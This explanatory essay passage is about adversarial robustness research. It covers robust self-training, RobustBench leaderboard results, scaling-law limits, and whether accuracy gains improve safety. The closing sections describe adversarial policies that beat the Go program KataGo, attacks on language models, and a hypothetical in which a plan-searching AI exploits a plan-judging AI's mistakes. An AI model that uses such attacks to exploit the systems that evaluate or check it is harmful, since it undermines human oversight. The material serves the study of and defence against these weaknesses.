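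In this task, test error and vulnerability fall together, as on the spheres. But almost all of the improvement in robustness comes after test error has become too low to measure. On a test set of 10,000 inputs, a learner with five examples and a learner with fourteen would probably both score 100%.

The researchers saw signs of the same shortage of data in CIFAR-10. An adversarially trained network classified the whole training set correctly even under attack, but on test pictures its accuracy was only 47% under attack and about 87% without it. On MNIST, the gap between training and test pictures was small. Their theory may explain this, since it shows that on nearly black-and-white pictures a classifier that rounds each pixel needs no more examples than an ordinary one.

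### What unlabelled pictures did to the trade-off

A shortage of data could also explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that this drop in accuracy shrank as the CIFAR-10 training set grew. They also showed how extra training examples can make a model less accurate even if every example is labeled correctly.

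Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and a second feature, x₂, is irrelevant. A learner that always chooses the smallest weights that fit its data starts with zero weight on both features. It then receives a correct example in which x₁, x₂ and y are all 1. The smallest weights that fit are 0.5 on each feature. The learner's weight for x₁ is now closer to the truth, but it has also started to use x₂. If the two features are uncorrelated and x₂ has more than three times the variance of x₁, the learner's predictions are worse on average than before. A second correct example in a different direction would determine both weights and remove the problem.

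To get more training examples without labelling them by hand, Raghunathan and colleagues used robust self-training, which several groups had recently proposed. An ordinary network labels a large collection of unlabelled pictures, and a new network then trains robustly on these pictures and the original data. They proved that in a simple linear setting with unlimited unlabelled data, this gives robustness without reducing accuracy. They then tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and attacks of size 8/255. TRADES, in the table, is a training method by Zhang and colleagues that balances natural error against boundary error.

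| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES, with unlabelled pictures | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The first two rows are the most direct evidence on whether improving accuracy also improves robustness. Training on the extra images removed a quarter of the ordinary network's test errors, but the network still misclassified practically every image under attack. With a training method designed for robustness, the same images raised robust accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points and also improved clean accuracy.

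The researchers found no trade-off to begin with for rotations and shifts. An ordinary network had 94.6% clean accuracy, but only 0.2% robust accuracy against rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised these figures to 95.0% and 73.9%, without extra pictures. This agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found for changes that occur in ordinary pictures.

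Changing the training method can also improve performance on new pictures, without more data. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of a network during training, to TRADES and to a version of robust self-training that used only labelled data. This improved both clean and robust accuracy on test pictures. They point out that researchers have developed many new loss functions for robustness, but most other parts of training are still designed for accuracy.

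### The record on RobustBench

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares robust models under the same conditions. It tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds an attack that works better against that model.

On its CIFAR-10 list, clean and robust accuracy have risen together. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255. A 2019 network that also learned from unlabelled photographs has 89.69% and 59.53%, and a 2023 network that learned from 50 million computer-generated pictures has 93.25% and 70.69%. The current leader, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), learned from 300 million generated pictures.

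The table shows some of the entries on RobustBench as of April 2026.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The leader with an add-on called MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS, an accurate and a robust network combined | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| A 2023 network trained with 10 million generated pictures | 93.69% | 63.89% |
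| A 2020 network with a penalty on its gradients | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Four of these models have clean accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but their robust accuracies range from 0.26% to 73.71%. So clean accuracy is almost useless for predicting a model's robustness unless one also knows how the model was trained. Among adversarially trained models, the two measures tend to rise together, partly because more data and larger networks improve both. However, the list isn't a representative sample, since researchers mostly submit models they believe are robust.

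The trade-off has become small on CIFAR-10. The leading model's clean accuracy is only about one point below the ordinary network's, and MixedNUTS's is slightly above it. But more accurate networks than the ordinary one exist, with the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to 100%. The gap between clean and robust accuracy is still wide, at 20 points for the leading model. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the leading model on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

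Random damage to pictures lowers accuracy much less than adversarial changes do. In August 2025, the best model on RobustBench's leaderboard for blur, noise and other corruptions had 96.56% accuracy on clean pictures and 92.78% on corrupted ones.

### How far scale can go

To see whether larger networks and more data could close the remaining gap, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight sizes of network on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality. They fitted the results with a formula for the loss,

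L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training pictures. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited supply of both. The other constants come from the fit, and both B and E also depend on how realistic the generated pictures are.

Using the formula, they found that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network less than a third of its size, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher.

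But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with perfectly realistic pictures. Training the leading network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰, roughly a billion times as many. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that 25,000 of the fastest processors at the time would need 3,000 years to do this. This is a very long extrapolation, and it applies only to the training method and type of network they studied.

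The predicted limit might be below 100% because some attacked pictures no longer match their labels. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the leading network had misclassified, and failed to recognise the original class reliably in 727. In 39% of those 727, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, such as a deer instead of a horse.

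If people could identify all the attacked pictures that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted limit. That match is suggestive, but the study was small. The attacks also targeted the network, so people might do worse against changes designed to fool them.

These pictures also cast doubt on an assumption in many of the experiments, that a change of 8/255 never alters the true label. For about 7% of test pictures, an attack on a robust network seems to have altered the label or left no clear object. The gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues reported also look less reassuring, since a much smaller change sometimes made people see a different class.

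Leaving out the 727 doubtful pictures raises the leading network's robust accuracy to only 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people. So most of the network's errors under attack are genuine.

The leader was still in first place in April 2026. An add-on called MeanSparse at first appeared to raise its robust accuracy to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the original score. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues judged that networks were still far less robust than human vision.

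### Is work on accuracy safety work?

On LessWrong, the commenter who proposed the polka dots also argued that if test error and vulnerability were one problem, reducing test error would improve safety, even though people usually call that capabilities research. Work on adversarial examples would also make systems more capable. In the extreme version of this view, every advance in software would be good and every advance in hardware would be bad.

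This argument can rest on three claims of very different strength: that a classifier with no errors would have no adversarial examples, that ordinary gains in accuracy make classifiers less vulnerable, and that these gains reduce vulnerability fast enough to matter.

Under the error-region definition, a classifier with no errors anywhere has no adversarial examples, and the quadratic network on the spheres shows that training can sometimes produce such a classifier. But zero error on the data distribution doesn't guarantee robustness, because errors can lie where there is no data. By the 3/N rule, no finite test set can confirm that the error rate on the distribution is zero.

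The evidence that ordinary gains in accuracy also improve robustness is mixed. The claim holds for attacks that stay on the data manifold and for the networks trained on the spheres. It mostly does not hold for ordinary training on photographs and attacks on pixels. Raghunathan and colleagues' network made a quarter fewer test errors but remained as vulnerable as before, and Stutz and colleagues saw almost no effect on robustness over a much wider range of training set sizes.

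Even where the link between test error and robustness is as strong as it can be, reducing test error may improve robustness far too slowly. On the 500-dimensional sphere, the error rate had to fall from 1% to about one in a million to double the ceiling from 0.10 to 0.21. If each generation of models made half as many errors as the last, that fall would take more than thirteen generations. Tripling the ceiling would require an error rate of roughly one in a trillion.

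The record also contradicts the extreme version of the claim about software and hardware. The gains on RobustBench came largely from more computing power, which is mostly a matter of hardware, and from better image generators, which other researchers had developed for their own purposes. Both are advances in capability, but like the 500,000 unlabelled pictures, they improved robustness only because someone used them in training that aimed for it.

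Work on robustness sometimes makes models more accurate, as training on rotations did. Training against small pixel changes has usually made them less accurate, though the drop in accuracy has shrunk. A safety researcher who works on this kind of robustness is therefore unlikely to speed up progress in accuracy much.

Even if improving accuracy also made models safer, an extra safety researcher might contribute little by working on it, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to make models more accurate. The case for separate research on robustness is strongest for the errors that remain when accuracy improves.

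Small changes to pictures may also be a poor guide to the errors that matter most for safety. Suppose one AI system judges whether plans are good and another searches for the plan the first rates highest. The search can find plans that the first system wrongly rates highly, even though nobody intends an attack, and it isn't limited to plans within a distance ε of a familiar one. A system that judges almost every ordinary plan correctly could still approve a terrible one. Adversarial training is hard to apply here because it relies on knowing which changes an adversary can make and what the right label is afterwards. Researchers can assume that a small change to a photograph leaves its label the same, but they have no such rule for plans.

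### Go programs and language models

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so a test of robustness involves no dispute about labels. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that won more than 97% of its games against the Go program KataGo at superhuman settings, even though human amateurs can beat the adversary. KataGo had become superhuman by playing against itself, but its skill in ordinary games had not removed these weaknesses.

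Work aimed directly at the problem has not solved it either. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. The Go results are therefore evidence against relying on general skill for robustness, but they also show that dedicated research may fail.

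*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that language models' scores on many safety benchmarks correlate highly with their general capability. Scores on such a benchmark would probably rise as models improved, even without safety research. But a high correlation can also mean that the benchmark mainly measures capability. A better model may do well on a fixed set of difficult inputs even though an adversary who searches for new ones can still find its mistakes.

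*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2025) compared models that differed in number of weights by a factor of about a thousand. Larger models weren't consistently harder to attack, but they gained more from adversarial training, and what they learned from it carried over better to new kinds of attack. At every model size, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more computing power, and the attacker's advantage grew when both sides used more.
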